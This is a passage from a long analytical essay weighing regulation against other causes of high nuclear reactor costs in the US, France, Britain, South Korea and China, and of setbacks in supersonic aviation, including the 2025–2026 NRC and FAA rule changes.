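The 72 per cent cannot be attributed to regulation alone, because engineers and supervisors cost more both when rules multiply and when managers run a site badly. In 1988, the government database behind these figures listed causes of both kinds: many new safety rules and standards, rework, designs that kept changing, too little time between engineering and construction, and low morale. Nobody has measured how much each contributed.

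Construction workers also became much less productive. Between 1976 and 1987 the amount of steel they installed per hour fell by 40 per cent and the amount of concrete by 50 per cent. Productivity fell across the construction industry, but five to six times faster at nuclear sites, with the sharpest drop just after Three Mile Island. Interviews at the time suggested that skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours. They waited for tools and materials, worked in overcrowded areas or got in the way of other crews. Missing tools and materials accounted for 27 per cent of the lost time and had little to do with safety rules.

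Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated the share of rising costs due to safety rules for only one part of the plant, the containment building. The cost of this airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 per cent of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting work on site, about 40 per cent to other losses of productivity, and about 30 per cent to research and development, which includes new designs and quality programmes. Some of that research responded to safety concerns. If all of it did, safety accounts for about 60 per cent of the increase, and possibly more if the rules also damaged morale.

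These shares are rough, because Eash-Gates and colleagues used their own judgement, supported by patents and engineering papers, to divide the fall in productivity among several causes. The split is also hard to reconcile with their finding that 80 per cent of the increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a new design with a steel shell five times as thick. They count that change as research and development. The shares can't be applied to the whole plant either, because the building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 per cent of the total in 1976 and 1987.

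Devanney's strong claim, that regulation is the main reason American reactors became so expensive, could therefore be true. Safety rules plausibly caused between about a third and well over half of the increase in cost. But his critics can point to late designs, badly run sites and a general decline in construction productivity, and no study has separated the effects of these on the cost of a whole plant from the effect of the rules.

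### Why utilities cancelled their orders

Utilities placed 115 orders with General Electric and Westinghouse from 1970 to 1974, but only 13 from 1975 to 1978. According to Power Magazine's *The Big Picture*, by 1983 they had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45 per cent of the capacity they had ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island.

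Slower growth in electricity demand is the most obvious reason. Before 1973 demand had grown by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it in ten years. Afterwards it grew by about 3 per cent a year, which raises it by only 34 per cent in ten years. A utility that had ordered enough plants to double its capacity in that time needed only about a third of them.

High interest rates made the remaining plants harder to pay for. If a utility spends money evenly over T years at a yearly interest rate r, its total cost at completion is

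overnight cost × (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

Interest adds about 14 per cent to the cost of construction at a rate of 5 per cent over five years, and 72 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent over ten years. Part of the high interest rates of the 1970s reflected inflation, so the real burden grew by less than the difference between these figures. Interest can't explain the rise in overnight costs, which exclude it, but it made every delay more expensive, including those that regulators caused.

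GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) lists weak demand first among five main reasons for cancellations and delays, followed by trouble raising money and a slow, uncoordinated regulatory system. The other two were doubts about the future of nuclear power and shortages of materials and skilled workers. The report covers power plants in general, and most of these problems also affected coal plants, which needed no licence from the NRC. *Nuclear plant cancellations*, a study of projects that utilities had abandoned by the end of 1982, warned that "demand, finance, or regulatory problems" could end more projects.

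Energy forecasters have recently revived interest in the cancellations by using them to estimate how often planned projects fail. One 2024 forecast used a failure rate of 45 per cent, based on American reactors between 1972 and 1982. Aksoy, Böse and colleagues argue in *Beyond Aggregate Failure Rates* that a single rate obscures when the trend in cancellations changed, what reasons utilities gave and what economic conditions they faced. They are examining the decisions reactor by reactor. The utilities' stated reasons may be unreliable, because a utility that hoped to recover its losses from customers would prefer to blame the economy or the government rather than its own planning.

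Weak demand explains the cancellations better than it explains the rising costs. A utility that expects to sell less electricity will cancel a reactor, but weak demand for electricity doesn't make concrete or engineers more expensive. At most, it raised costs by leading some utilities to slow construction, so they had to pay their staff for longer. Regulation probably contributed to both the cancellations and the rising costs, although orders would have fallen steeply after 1974 even if the rules had stayed the same.

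### Could reactors have cost a tenth as much?

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, used the Lovering data to estimate what reactors would have cost if the early trend had continued. American costs fell by 23 per cent with each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity until that capacity, counting reactors from the start of construction, reached 32 gigawatts. Costs then rose by 94 per cent with each doubling. Lang (2017) dates the turning point to 1967 in *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's*.

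By 2015 capacity had reached 497 gigawatts, almost four more doublings. Extending the early trend that far gives an American cost of $349 a kilowatt, 9 per cent of the $3,881 that Lang takes as the actual cost in 2015. The claim that nuclear power could have cost a tenth as much comes from this comparison, which covers only construction and leaves out interest, fuel and staff.

The result depends heavily on the learning rate after 1967. Lang's figures imply a cost of about $980 a kilowatt at the turning point, so one can recalculate the 2015 cost for slower learning:

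| Learning rate after 1967 | Cost per kilowatt in 2015 | Share of actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (Lang's assumption) | $349 | 9% |
| 10% | about $650 | 17% |
| 5% | about $800 | 21% |
| None | about $980 | 25% |

If costs had stopped falling in 1967 and stayed level, reactors in 2015 would have cost a quarter of what they actually did. This estimate doesn't depend on extending a trend, but it does depend on the uncertain cost of the turnkey plants. The estimate of a tenth is lower only because it assumes that costs would have kept falling as quickly as they did when reactors were growing from 60 megawatts to 600.

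Lang sees no physical or technical reason why the early trend could not have continued, and points to other complex technologies whose costs fell at similar rates for 50 years. But the resulting cost of $349 a kilowatt is implausibly low. EIA assumed that a new coal plant would cost $1,170 a kilowatt in 2002 dollars, or about $1,400 in 2010 dollars. A nuclear plant needs a turbine, a generator and a cooling system, as a coal plant does, plus a reactor and containment building, so it is unlikely to cost only a quarter as much.

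Lang also estimates that more nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths, mostly from air pollution. Lang assumes that the world would have had about six times as much nuclear capacity in 2015 as it did, and that the additional reactors would have replaced coal first and then gas.

The true loss could be larger than Lang calculated, because his figure for the actual cost, $3,881, was an estimate for a new plant. The two reactors that Georgia Power and its partners finished at the Vogtle site in 2023 and 2024 cost about twice as much, in the same 2010 dollars. Lang suspects that public fear of nuclear power and the political response to it caused the increase, but he did not investigate the cause. His estimate of the loss therefore includes the cost of everything that went wrong after 1967, including mistakes by utilities and reactor makers that no regulator required.

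## Nuclear power under other regulators and under new US rules

South Korea and China have built reactors far more cheaply than the United States, as we would expect if American rules were the main reason reactors became expensive. But French costs also rose, although French regulation was stable, and Britain's worst failure began when its nuclear inspectorate was small and its licences were short.

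### France

Between 1971 and 1999 France built 58 pressurised-water reactors, the type most American utilities had chosen. One state-owned utility, EDF, managed every site and ordered reactors in large batches. The early reactors were modelled closely on American plants, under licence from Westinghouse.

Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, describes France's regulation as stable and its reactors as highly standardised, but found that the cost per kilowatt, after inflation, more than tripled between the first and last generations. Grubler (2009), in a fuller account titled *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, reports that construction times doubled.

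| Series | Capacity of each reactor | Number built | Average construction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 MW | 6 | 63 months |
| CP1 | 900 MW | 18 | 65 months |
| CP2 | 900 MW | 10 | 67 months |
| P4 | 1,300 MW | 8 | 78 months |
| P'4 | 1,300 MW | 12 | 90 months |
| N4 | 1,500 MW | 4 | 126 months |

Construction time hardly changed over the first 34 reactors. It rose when EDF moved to larger reactors and again as French engineers replaced more of the Westinghouse design with their own. The N4, an entirely French design, had many technical problems. EDF also had less reason to hurry by then, because demand for electricity had grown more slowly than planned. In 1973, planners had expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but it used 430.

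Later research reduced the estimated rise in cost. Grubler had to estimate each generation's cost from EDF's yearly investment, because the national audit office did not publish construction costs until 2012. Using the audit office's figures, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, found that the cost rose from about €920 a kilowatt for two reactors finished in 1980 to €2,200 for two finished in 2000, a 2.4-fold increase, or 4.5 per cent a year.

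The American cost figures rise 14-fold in 17 years, or about 17 per cent a year. American costs clearly rose faster, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because the American figures end with Shoreham, an extremely expensive plant on Long Island that never operated commercially after local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning.

In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque also used the audit figures and found that costs fell with experience as long as EDF kept building the same size and type of reactor. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found a similar effect across France and the United States, but only when the same firm managed the construction of the same model. American utilities used many designs and construction managers, so they lost much of this benefit regardless of what their regulator did.

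France therefore weakens the claim that American regulators in particular made nuclear power expensive, but it is weaker evidence about safety requirements in general. Engineers designed the N4 partly to reflect the lessons of Three Mile Island. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel also found that reactors cost more in countries and years with a larger stock of nuclear patents, which they attribute to inventions that made reactors safer but more complex. Safety requirements can make a design more expensive even if inspectors never interrupt construction.

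### Britain's early success and the reactor that followed

Britain's nuclear history is harder to explain by regulation, because the state gave its engineers money and authority and mostly left them alone. Alex Chalmers' *Why British nuclear flopped*, in Works in Progress, reports that Britain built 26 Magnox reactors, a gas-cooled design that ran on natural uranium, between 1956 and 1971. Officials usually approved a station within months, and most reactors were supplying electricity four to five years after construction began. The nuclear inspectorate started in 1959 with 13 inspectors, and its first licence, for the Bradwell station, had seven conditions.

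Magnox electricity seems to have been fairly cheap. One reconstruction puts its lifetime cost at 8 pence a kilowatt-hour in today's money, against 13.3 pence for Hinkley Point C, the station under construction in Somerset. Chalmers also writes that electricity from Hinkley will cost six times as much as electricity from an early British reactor or a modern South Korean one. The pence figures make Hinkley's electricity only 1.7 times as expensive as Magnox electricity, so the sixfold figure may refer to construction costs.

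The trouble began in 1965, when the government chose the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor (AGR) for Dungeness B in Kent. The AGR ran much hotter than the Magnox and was expected to be more efficient, but nobody had built one at full size. The winning company had submitted a token bid to show that it was still in business, and the Atomic Energy Authority, which wanted its own design to win, secretly helped with the paperwork. The boilers did not fit the space available, workers welded steel badly, and the company collapsed four years into the job. The first reactor started up in 1983, 13 years late and four times over budget.

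Regulators played some part, since inspectors ordered extensive redesigns at Dungeness. But they did not choose the untested design, accept the unrealistic bid or start four more AGR stations before the first one worked. Different groups of companies built those stations, and each had to solve similar reactor and boiler problems separately.

Construction of the last two AGR stations, Heysham 2 and Torness, went much better, although Britain had tightened its regulation. The stations shared a design and took eight years each, and Heysham 2's cost was within 5 per cent of the original estimate. In 1974 the government had moved the inspectorate into an independent safety agency, which required risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". By then the government had also merged the competing builders into one company.

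The AGRs also ran far better under new management. The English reactors were available 47 per cent of the time in 1990 and 76 per cent in 1996, an improvement Chalmers compares to gaining two new power stations. Managers had copied maintenance methods from better plants abroad and begun to pay engineers for finding improvements. Bad management was therefore at least partly responsible for the earlier poor performance.

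The economist John Kay writes in *Britain's 'great leap forward' was start of nuclear power failure* that the engineers in charge hid the scale of the failure from the public until the government tried to sell the industry in the late 1980s. The state electricity board had estimated that dismantling its stations would cost £10.4 billion, in 2025 prices, but auditors raised the figure to between £22 billion and £36 billion. Investors refused to buy the stations, and in 1995 the government announced that it would not pay for new ones.

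### What made Hinkley Point C so expensive

Britain's more recent record supports the regulation explanation better. For Hinkley Point C, the regulator required an analogue backup control system, although Chinese, French and Finnish regulators had accepted two digital systems as enough. The backup took 12 years to design, approve and build. In all, British requirements led to about 7,000 design changes, 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete.

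Yet Sizewell B, which Britain finished in 1995, cost about a third as much per gigawatt as Hinkley Point C. Builders completed it in seven years under the same independent agency and the same principle of reducing risk, and with backup systems that the original American design lacked. Using a third more steel doesn't triple the price of a power station, so the redesign and delay that came with the changes at Hinkley must have cost more than the materials. Some of the difference may also come from Britain's two-decade break from building reactors and its shift to private finance.

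British writers disagree about which of these mattered most. Policy Exchange's *A Brief History of Civil Nuclear Energy in the UK* says overregulation still hinders the industry. Pollock (2024), in *Britain's Nuclear Power Industry and the Prospect of its Revival*, blames the government for expecting commercial firms to pay for large stations. An influential 1977 article condemned the AGR and Concorde as two great British errors, and the physicist Richard Jones suspects in Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* that it left the Treasury afraid of large projects.

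For nuclear power, Britain's experience is mainly evidence against the strong version of the claim, that heavy regulation is the main reason reactors aren't cheap. If that were true, the AGR should have succeeded. The changes at Hinkley are good evidence for the weak version.

Chalmers makes a narrower argument about regulation that fits Britain better. Until 1974 the British ministry that licensed reactors also wanted them built, so it had reasons to avoid both accidents and delay. An independent agency takes the blame for an accident but gains nothing from a new power station. He points out that France had no independent nuclear regulator until 2006 and that the South Korean prime minister's office is closely involved in regulation. The theory is plausible, but French costs more than doubled before 2006, so giving a regulator a reason to approve reactors is not enough to keep their costs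 down.

### South Korea, China and the same reactor in different countries

South Korea is the best evidence that reactors need not become more expensive. In the cost data that Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected, the overnight cost of its reactors fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* uses such international data to dispute the idea of "intrinsic negative learning", in which reactors get more expensive as people build more of them.

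The Korean figures came from the country's own utility, and some of the savings may reflect poor quality control. In 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts, and the government shut down several reactors. But forging a certificate saves only the cost of a test, which is small compared with the cost of a reactor.

China publishes few audited costs, but outside estimates mostly put its recent reactors at $2,000 to $3,000 a kilowatt. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost roughly $11,000 a kilowatt in recent prices. Chinese companies usually build reactors of their own standard designs in five to seven years.

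Two foreign designs allow a closer comparison, because companies have built each of them under more than one regulator.

| Design | Reactor | Construction began | First electricity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000 (Westinghouse) | Sanmen 1, China | 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
| AP1000 (Westinghouse) | Vogtle 3, United States | 2013 | 2023 | 10 |
| EPR (French-German) | Taishan 1, China | 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
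| EPR (French-German) | Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2005 | 2022 | 17 |
| EPR (French-German) | Flamanville 3, France | 2007 | 2024 | 17 |

The AP1000 took almost as long to build in China as in Georgia. Both projects began before engineers had finished the detailed design, and faulty coolant pumps delayed the Chinese one. An unfinished design seems to cause long delays under either regulator. The EPR took nearly twice as long to build in Europe as in China, but experience differed as well as regulation. The European builders had little recent experience, while China was building more than a dozen other reactors at the time.

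Cost differed much more than time, and wages are an obvious reason. Suppose that labour makes up 60 per cent of the cost of an American reactor and that Chinese workers earn a fifth as much. If everything else stayed the same, the Chinese reactor would cost

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52 per cent of the American price

These are round numbers, but they suggest that wages could account for about half of the American cost and still leave a large difference. Wages don't explain why South Korean reactors got cheaper, since Korean wages rose steeply over the same decades.

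Cheap state finance strongly affects the price of electricity, but it can't explain the difference in overnight cost, which excludes interest. By the earlier formula, interest during construction adds 8 per cent to the overnight cost of a five-year project financed at 3 per cent, and 72 per cent to that of a ten-year project financed at 10 per cent. State backing also makes it easier to promise a builder ten reactors instead of one, so suppliers can keep their factories open and their crews together.

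France, South Korea and China all combined state finance with steady orders and repeated designs, and each had a government that wanted the reactors built. With so few countries, nobody can cleanly separate these advantages from the effect of regulation. The French research does show, however, that repeating a design with the same builder lowers cost within a single country, where the regulator and the source of finance stay the same.

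### Whether other countries are independent tests

A defender of the regulation explanation could object that American designs and safety rules spread around the world, so bad American rules would have raised costs everywhere. If the results in different countries are correlated, a rough formula for the number of independent cases is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of countries and ρ is the average correlation between them. With four countries and a correlation of 0.5, the number is 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6. The correlation is a guess, but the objection is clearly right that four countries provide much less evidence than they seem to.

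It applies best to France, which copied American plants and adjusted its later designs after the Three Mile Island accident. It hardly applies to the AGR, which was designed in Britain, licensed by British inspectors, and in serious trouble long before that accident.

South Korea's experience suggests that American safety standards alone do not make reactors expensive. The country's standard reactors descend from those of an American company, Combustion Engineering, and its regulator drew heavily on American safety standards, yet its costs did not rise as American costs did. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) even certified a recent Korean design, the APR1400, in 2019, but no American utility has ordered one. American regulation could still be the problem if the NRC enforces similar standards more rigidly on site or changes them more often during construction.

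### The American reforms

The United States is now changing its own rules, which allows a comparison within one country. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up licensing and cut fees for companies developing advanced reactors. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The administration wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050.

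The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued two important final rules so far. One, decided on 22 October 2026, allows companies applying for a commercial licence to rely on test data from reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense). Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes this as the first major change to the reactor regulations under the order. Applicants must still meet all the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial plant differs from the test reactor. The order had gone further, calling for reviews of tested designs to focus solely on new risks, according to the NRC's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*.

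Under the second rule, of 30 October, hearings in which opponents contest a licence will run alongside the NRC staff's technical review. These hearings used to wait until the review was finished, and often took years. The NRC expects most to end within about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

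Most of the other changes were still proposals at the end of October:

| Proposed rule | Proposed | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Microreactors | May 2026 | A separate route to a licence for very small reactors |
| Licensing, oversight and siting | July 2026 | New rules on quality assurance, plant changes and locations |
| Radiation protection | Summer 2026 | An end to "as low as reasonably achievable" |
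| Environmental reviews | Summer 2026 | A narrower scope |
| Reactor operation and design | September 2026 | Less reporting, more flexible control-room staffing, no expiry date for standard design approvals |

The July proposal alone runs to 553 pages, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the September proposal would also apply to existing plants. The executive order set a deadline of the end of 2026, but the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the work would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

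The two October rules mainly shorten the wait for a licence. In the 1970s, such waits raised construction costs much less than rework and interruptions on site did. The pending rules on quality assurance and plant changes may therefore affect cost more than either of the final ones.

### Which reactors have licences, and what the pilot reactors did

No company has yet taken a power reactor from application to licence under the October rules, which are only now taking effect. The NRC had already become faster without them. It finished its safety review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application, and authorised construction in early 2026. The NRC's new target is also 18 months, so a determined regulator could meet it under the old regulations. *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026) reports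 that only a handful of reactors are under construction in the United States and that experts expect few, if any, to come online before 2030.

The Department of Energy has moved faster with test reactors, which it can authorise without an NRC licence. In August 2025 it selected 11 projects and aimed to have at least three reactors reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reports that four companies met that date: Antares and Valar Atomics in June, Deployable Energy on 1 July and Aalo Atomics on 4 July. It adds that Oklo had followed by 6 August.

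This is impressive, but the Antares and Aalo reactors are still far from being power stations. They reached criticality at zero power, which means they gave off almost no heat. John Wagner, director of the Idaho National Laboratory, wrote in a post, "This is not electricity generation" (quoted in Patel (2026), *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*). A zero-power reactor builds up little radioactive waste and needs hardly any cooling, so it is much easier to build and approve. In late October the Department of Energy was still reviewing Mark-1, the Antares reactor meant to produce electricity (Patel (2026), *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*).

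The pilot programme supports the weak version of the regulation explanation. Within a year of the programme selecting its projects, Antares had built the first new type of reactor to reach criticality at the Idaho laboratory in more than 50 years. But Antares had also raised more than $140 million from private investors and received scarce fuel from the government, so the change in permission may not be the only reason it moved quickly. The department still requires preliminary and final safety analyses, much as the NRC does, so the pilots are evidence of what can happen under quicker regulation, not without regulation.

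### Safety and the regulator's independence

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security think tank, argued in September 2026 that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because the commission must now send rule changes to the White House for approval. Nieh denied this. He told Reuters that the NRC follows the administration's general policies, as other agencies do, but makes its own regulatory decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it.

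His assurance is hard to check from outside. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance wants more reactors and thinks many of the proposed rules would help. But its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* asks the NRC for stronger safeguards and much more openness, including about the commissioners' voting records and the advice they receive from staff.

The most disputed proposal would replace the principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed requirements. The NRC says it would set these well below the levels known to harm health. Critics object that nobody can show that very small doses are harmless.

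The Department of Energy is also in an awkward position, because it both promotes nuclear power and approves the pilot reactors, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with commercial plants until 1975. Chalmers would see an advantage in this, because someone in the approval process wants the reactor built. But the Japanese inquiry into Fukushima blamed the accident on collusion between regulators and the industry. One serious accident could cost the American industry more than the new rules save.

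Critics and supporters both have reason to worry about how long the reforms will last. A company that orders a reactor in 2028 may still be building it in 2034, under a different president. The company may not order one if it expects the next administration to restore the old rules.

### What results would count, and when

The first useful evidence will be approval times. If the NRC completes its main rules in 2027 and companies apply that year, decisions should arrive by the end of 2029. Reviews of about 18 months for several different designs would show that licensing can be much faster. Faster reviews would support the weak version only if companies then started building reactors.

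Existing plants could provide early evidence about radiation rules. If Devanney is right that the dose principle is a major cause of high costs, these plants should spend less on radiation protection within two or three years of the principle's removal, and their owners would report the savings. Negligible savings would count against his theory, but would be weaker evidence about the cost of designing a new plant.

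Construction costs will take until the mid-2030s. A plant with a licence in 2029 might open in 2034, and the first unit of a new design is usually expensive, so the later units matter more. At a 10 per cent learning rate, the eighth unit costs

0.9^3 ≈ 73 per cent as much as the first

If, by about 2037, American companies have built several units of one design for less than $4,000 a kilowatt in 2010 dollars (roughly half the cost of Vogtle), with each batch cheaper than the last, that would strongly support the claim that regulation had kept American reactors expensive. The evidence would be stronger if other large construction projects had not become cheaper too. If approvals are quick and the rules stay relaxed, but reactors still cost about as much as Vogtle, regulation was probably not the main obstacle, unless the industry needs longer than ten years to recover.

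Canada will provide a useful comparison because Ontario is building the BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority also plans to build in the United States. If the American reactors cost much more than the Canadian ones after the reforms, investigators could check whether site inspections and required changes explain the difference. If both are equally expensive, the reactor itself or the way North American companies build large projects would be a more likely cause of the high cost than the NRC.

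## Aerospace: supersonic airliners, small aircraft and rockets

Regulation explains less about aerospace than about nuclear power. Concorde lost money on ocean routes that the American supersonic ban did not cover, and sales of small American aircraft collapsed even for models that were already approved. Rockets became much cheaper although every commercial launch needed a licence. But certification helped keep old aircraft designs in production, and the supersonic ban probably discouraged companies from developing quieter supersonic aircraft.

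### How an aircraft gets approved

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, approves the design of an aircraft before it approves the factory. A company applies for a type certificate and agrees with the FAA on which safety standards apply, usually those in force on the date of the application. If the aircraft has a feature that the standards don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The company then has to prove that the design complies by submitting calculations, testing parts on the ground (often until they break) and flying prototypes.

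A production certificate allows the company to build copies of the approved design. To get one, the company must show that its quality system will catch bad parts and poor workmanship. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly.

The approval a design change needs depends on its size. If the change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or handling, the company can usually approve it through a procedure that the FAA has already accepted. A bigger change requires an amended type certificate, or a supplemental one if another company makes the change. If the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole aircraft, the company must apply for a new certificate. A significant change generally has to meet the latest standards, but the parts it doesn't affect only have to meet the old ones.

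Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to keep modifying an old design. Boeing got its type certificate for the 737 in 1967, and the FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to it. Boeing put larger engines on the old, low airframe, which changed how the aircraft handled, and added software to compensate. Faulty sensor readings triggered that software before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required pilots to retrain in a simulator, so it had a second regulatory reason to change as little as possible.

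Aircraft makers work to more stable standards than American reactor builders did in the 1970s. The standards for an airliner normally stay fixed for five years after the company applies for certification, so it knows what it has to build. The FAA can order changes later if it finds a danger, but it doesn't routinely apply new standards to half-built aircraft.

### Concorde and the ocean routes

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the FAA tested public reaction by having military jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of the residents said they could not learn to live with them. In 1973 the agency banned civil supersonic flight over the United States. According to *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA's proposal to replace the ban, researchers at the time could not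 identify an acceptable level of boom, so the agency banned supersonic speed instead of setting a noise limit.

The ban did not apply over the oceans, so Concorde is a useful test of whether regulation held back supersonic airliners. British Airways and Air France flew it across the Atlantic at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. The authority that runs New York's airports kept it out until late 1977, but its best route was available for most of the next 26 years.

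Concorde burned 14 to 17 litres of fuel per passenger for every 100 kilometres, about four times as much as a modern airliner, partly because supersonic wings produce only about half the lift for the same drag. It had around 100 seats, and its range of about 7,000 kilometres was enough for London to New York but not for Los Angeles to Tokyo, so it could not make the long Pacific crossings where speed would have saved the most time.

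Boom Supersonic, an American company developing a supersonic airliner, says that a return ticket on Concorde between New York and London cost about $20,000 in 2016 dollars, and that the plane often flew with only a quarter of its seats filled. Boom has an interest in making Concorde look bad, and the fare was not always so high. According to Travel Radar, a return ticket cost £2,399 in 1983, only 21 per cent more than first class on an ordinary airliner.

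Travel Radar also puts 1972 operating costs at $3,800 an hour for Concorde and $1,835 an hour for a Boeing 707. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the time, so each flight would have cost about the same. But a 707 typically had 140 seats or more, and the new Boeing 747 had over 350, so a seat on Concorde cost more to provide. The price of oil then roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which raised costs most for the aircraft that burned the most fuel per seat.

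Sixteen airlines had taken options on 74 Concordes. Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973, two months before the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land, but the FAA had proposed the ban in 1970, so both airlines could anticipate it. Only the British and French state airlines bought any. *Concorde History* reports that the 16 production aircraft cost £654 million to build and that the two governments recovered only £278 million, or 43 per cent. The governments gave the last five to the airlines for a franc or a pound each, and subsidised operations until 1984.

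A defender of the regulation explanation could reply that the ban made the market too small for costs to come down. The manufacturers had forecast sales of 350 aircraft. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, the figure that Theodore Wright found for aircraft labour in 1936, the 350th Concorde would have cost

0.8^(log2(350 ÷ 16)) ≈ 37 per cent as much to build as the 16th

That might have been enough for sales to cover production costs. But building more aircraft would not have made each one burn less fuel, and the governments had also spent more than £1 billion on development.

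The Soviet Union allowed supersonic passenger flights over land. Its Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata from November 1977, but Aeroflot ended the service after a Tu-144 crashed on a test flight in May 1978. The aircraft was too unreliable for the service to provide much evidence about demand, but its failure shows that permission to fly over land was not enough to sustain a supersonic passenger service.

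High fuel use and a small cabin therefore explain Concorde's failure better than the ban does. The ban more convincingly explains why Concorde had no successor. It restricted speed rather than noise, so even a quiet supersonic airliner could not have flown at full speed from New York to Los Angeles, and companies had little reason to develop one. Payne argues in *One Giant Leap Backward* (2024) that the ban is outdated and holds back the technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger Flights* (2018) concluded more cautiously that the restrictions might have to change before new supersonic aircraft could be commercially viable.

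Companies didn't know what airport noise limits they would face either. The FAA proposed limits for supersonic aircraft in 1990, withdrew them in 1994, proposed new ones in 2020 and then put them aside for international talks. It said in policy statements that companies should expect the same limits as for ordinary airliners, but engineers could not rely on that when choosing an engine.

### The rule that would replace the ban

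President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on 6 June 2025. The agency announced a proposed replacement on 30 June 2026 and took comments until 17 August, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens (2026). It has not issued a final rule, so the ban still applies. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill to end the ban, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent* (2026).

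Under the proposal, an airline could fly at any speed as long as the pressure of the boom at ground level stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom measured about 1.9. The airline would have to convince the FAA only once that it could meet the limit. At present a company needs special authorisation for supersonic test flights in a specified area. The aircraft developer Hermeus obtained such an authorisation in April, which is described in the FAA's *Petition for Authorization To Exceed Mach 1* (2026).

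The proposal is a performance standard, but the limit is so low that it favours one method. Sound travels faster in warm air, so a shock wave heading down from the cold upper atmosphere bends upwards as it reaches warmer air. If the aircraft is flying slowly enough, the boom never reaches the ground. Engineers call this Mach cutoff. The speed of sound in metres per second is about 20.05 × √T, where T is the temperature in kelvins. At a cruising altitude where T is 217 and a ground temperature of 288 (15°C), the highest boom-free speed in still air is

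√(288 ÷ 217) ≈ Mach 1.15

This is about 1,225 kilometres an hour, compared with 900 for an ordinary airliner. It would save about 70 minutes on the 4,000-kilometre flight from New York to Los Angeles. Mach 1.7, the speed Boom plans for ocean flights, would save more than two hours. Even if the FAA adopts the rule, a Mach 1.7 airliner will therefore lose nearly half of its potential time saving over land.

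NASA's X-59 research aircraft instead has a long, thin shape meant to soften the boom to a thump at higher speeds. The FAA says that this technology needs more research and that any boom above 0.11 pounds per square foot would remain illegal. International regulators don't expect to finish a standard for softer booms until 2031.

The new rule would not be enough to get an airliner approved either. The FAA must set take-off and landing noise limits before it can issue a type certificate, and it doesn't expect any company to apply based on the new rule alone. It planned to propose those limits later in 2026, according to its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026).

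### What Boom has flown

Boom's XB-1, a single-seat test aircraft built at one-third scale, first broke the sound barrier in January 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) calls it the first independently developed jet to do so. On 10 February 2025 it flew supersonically without a sonic boom reaching the ground. The FAA cites that flight as evidence that the ban is no longer necessary.

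Both flights took place while the ban was in force, under a special authorisation that let Boom test the idea. The rules still prevented anyone from selling tickets for such a flight.

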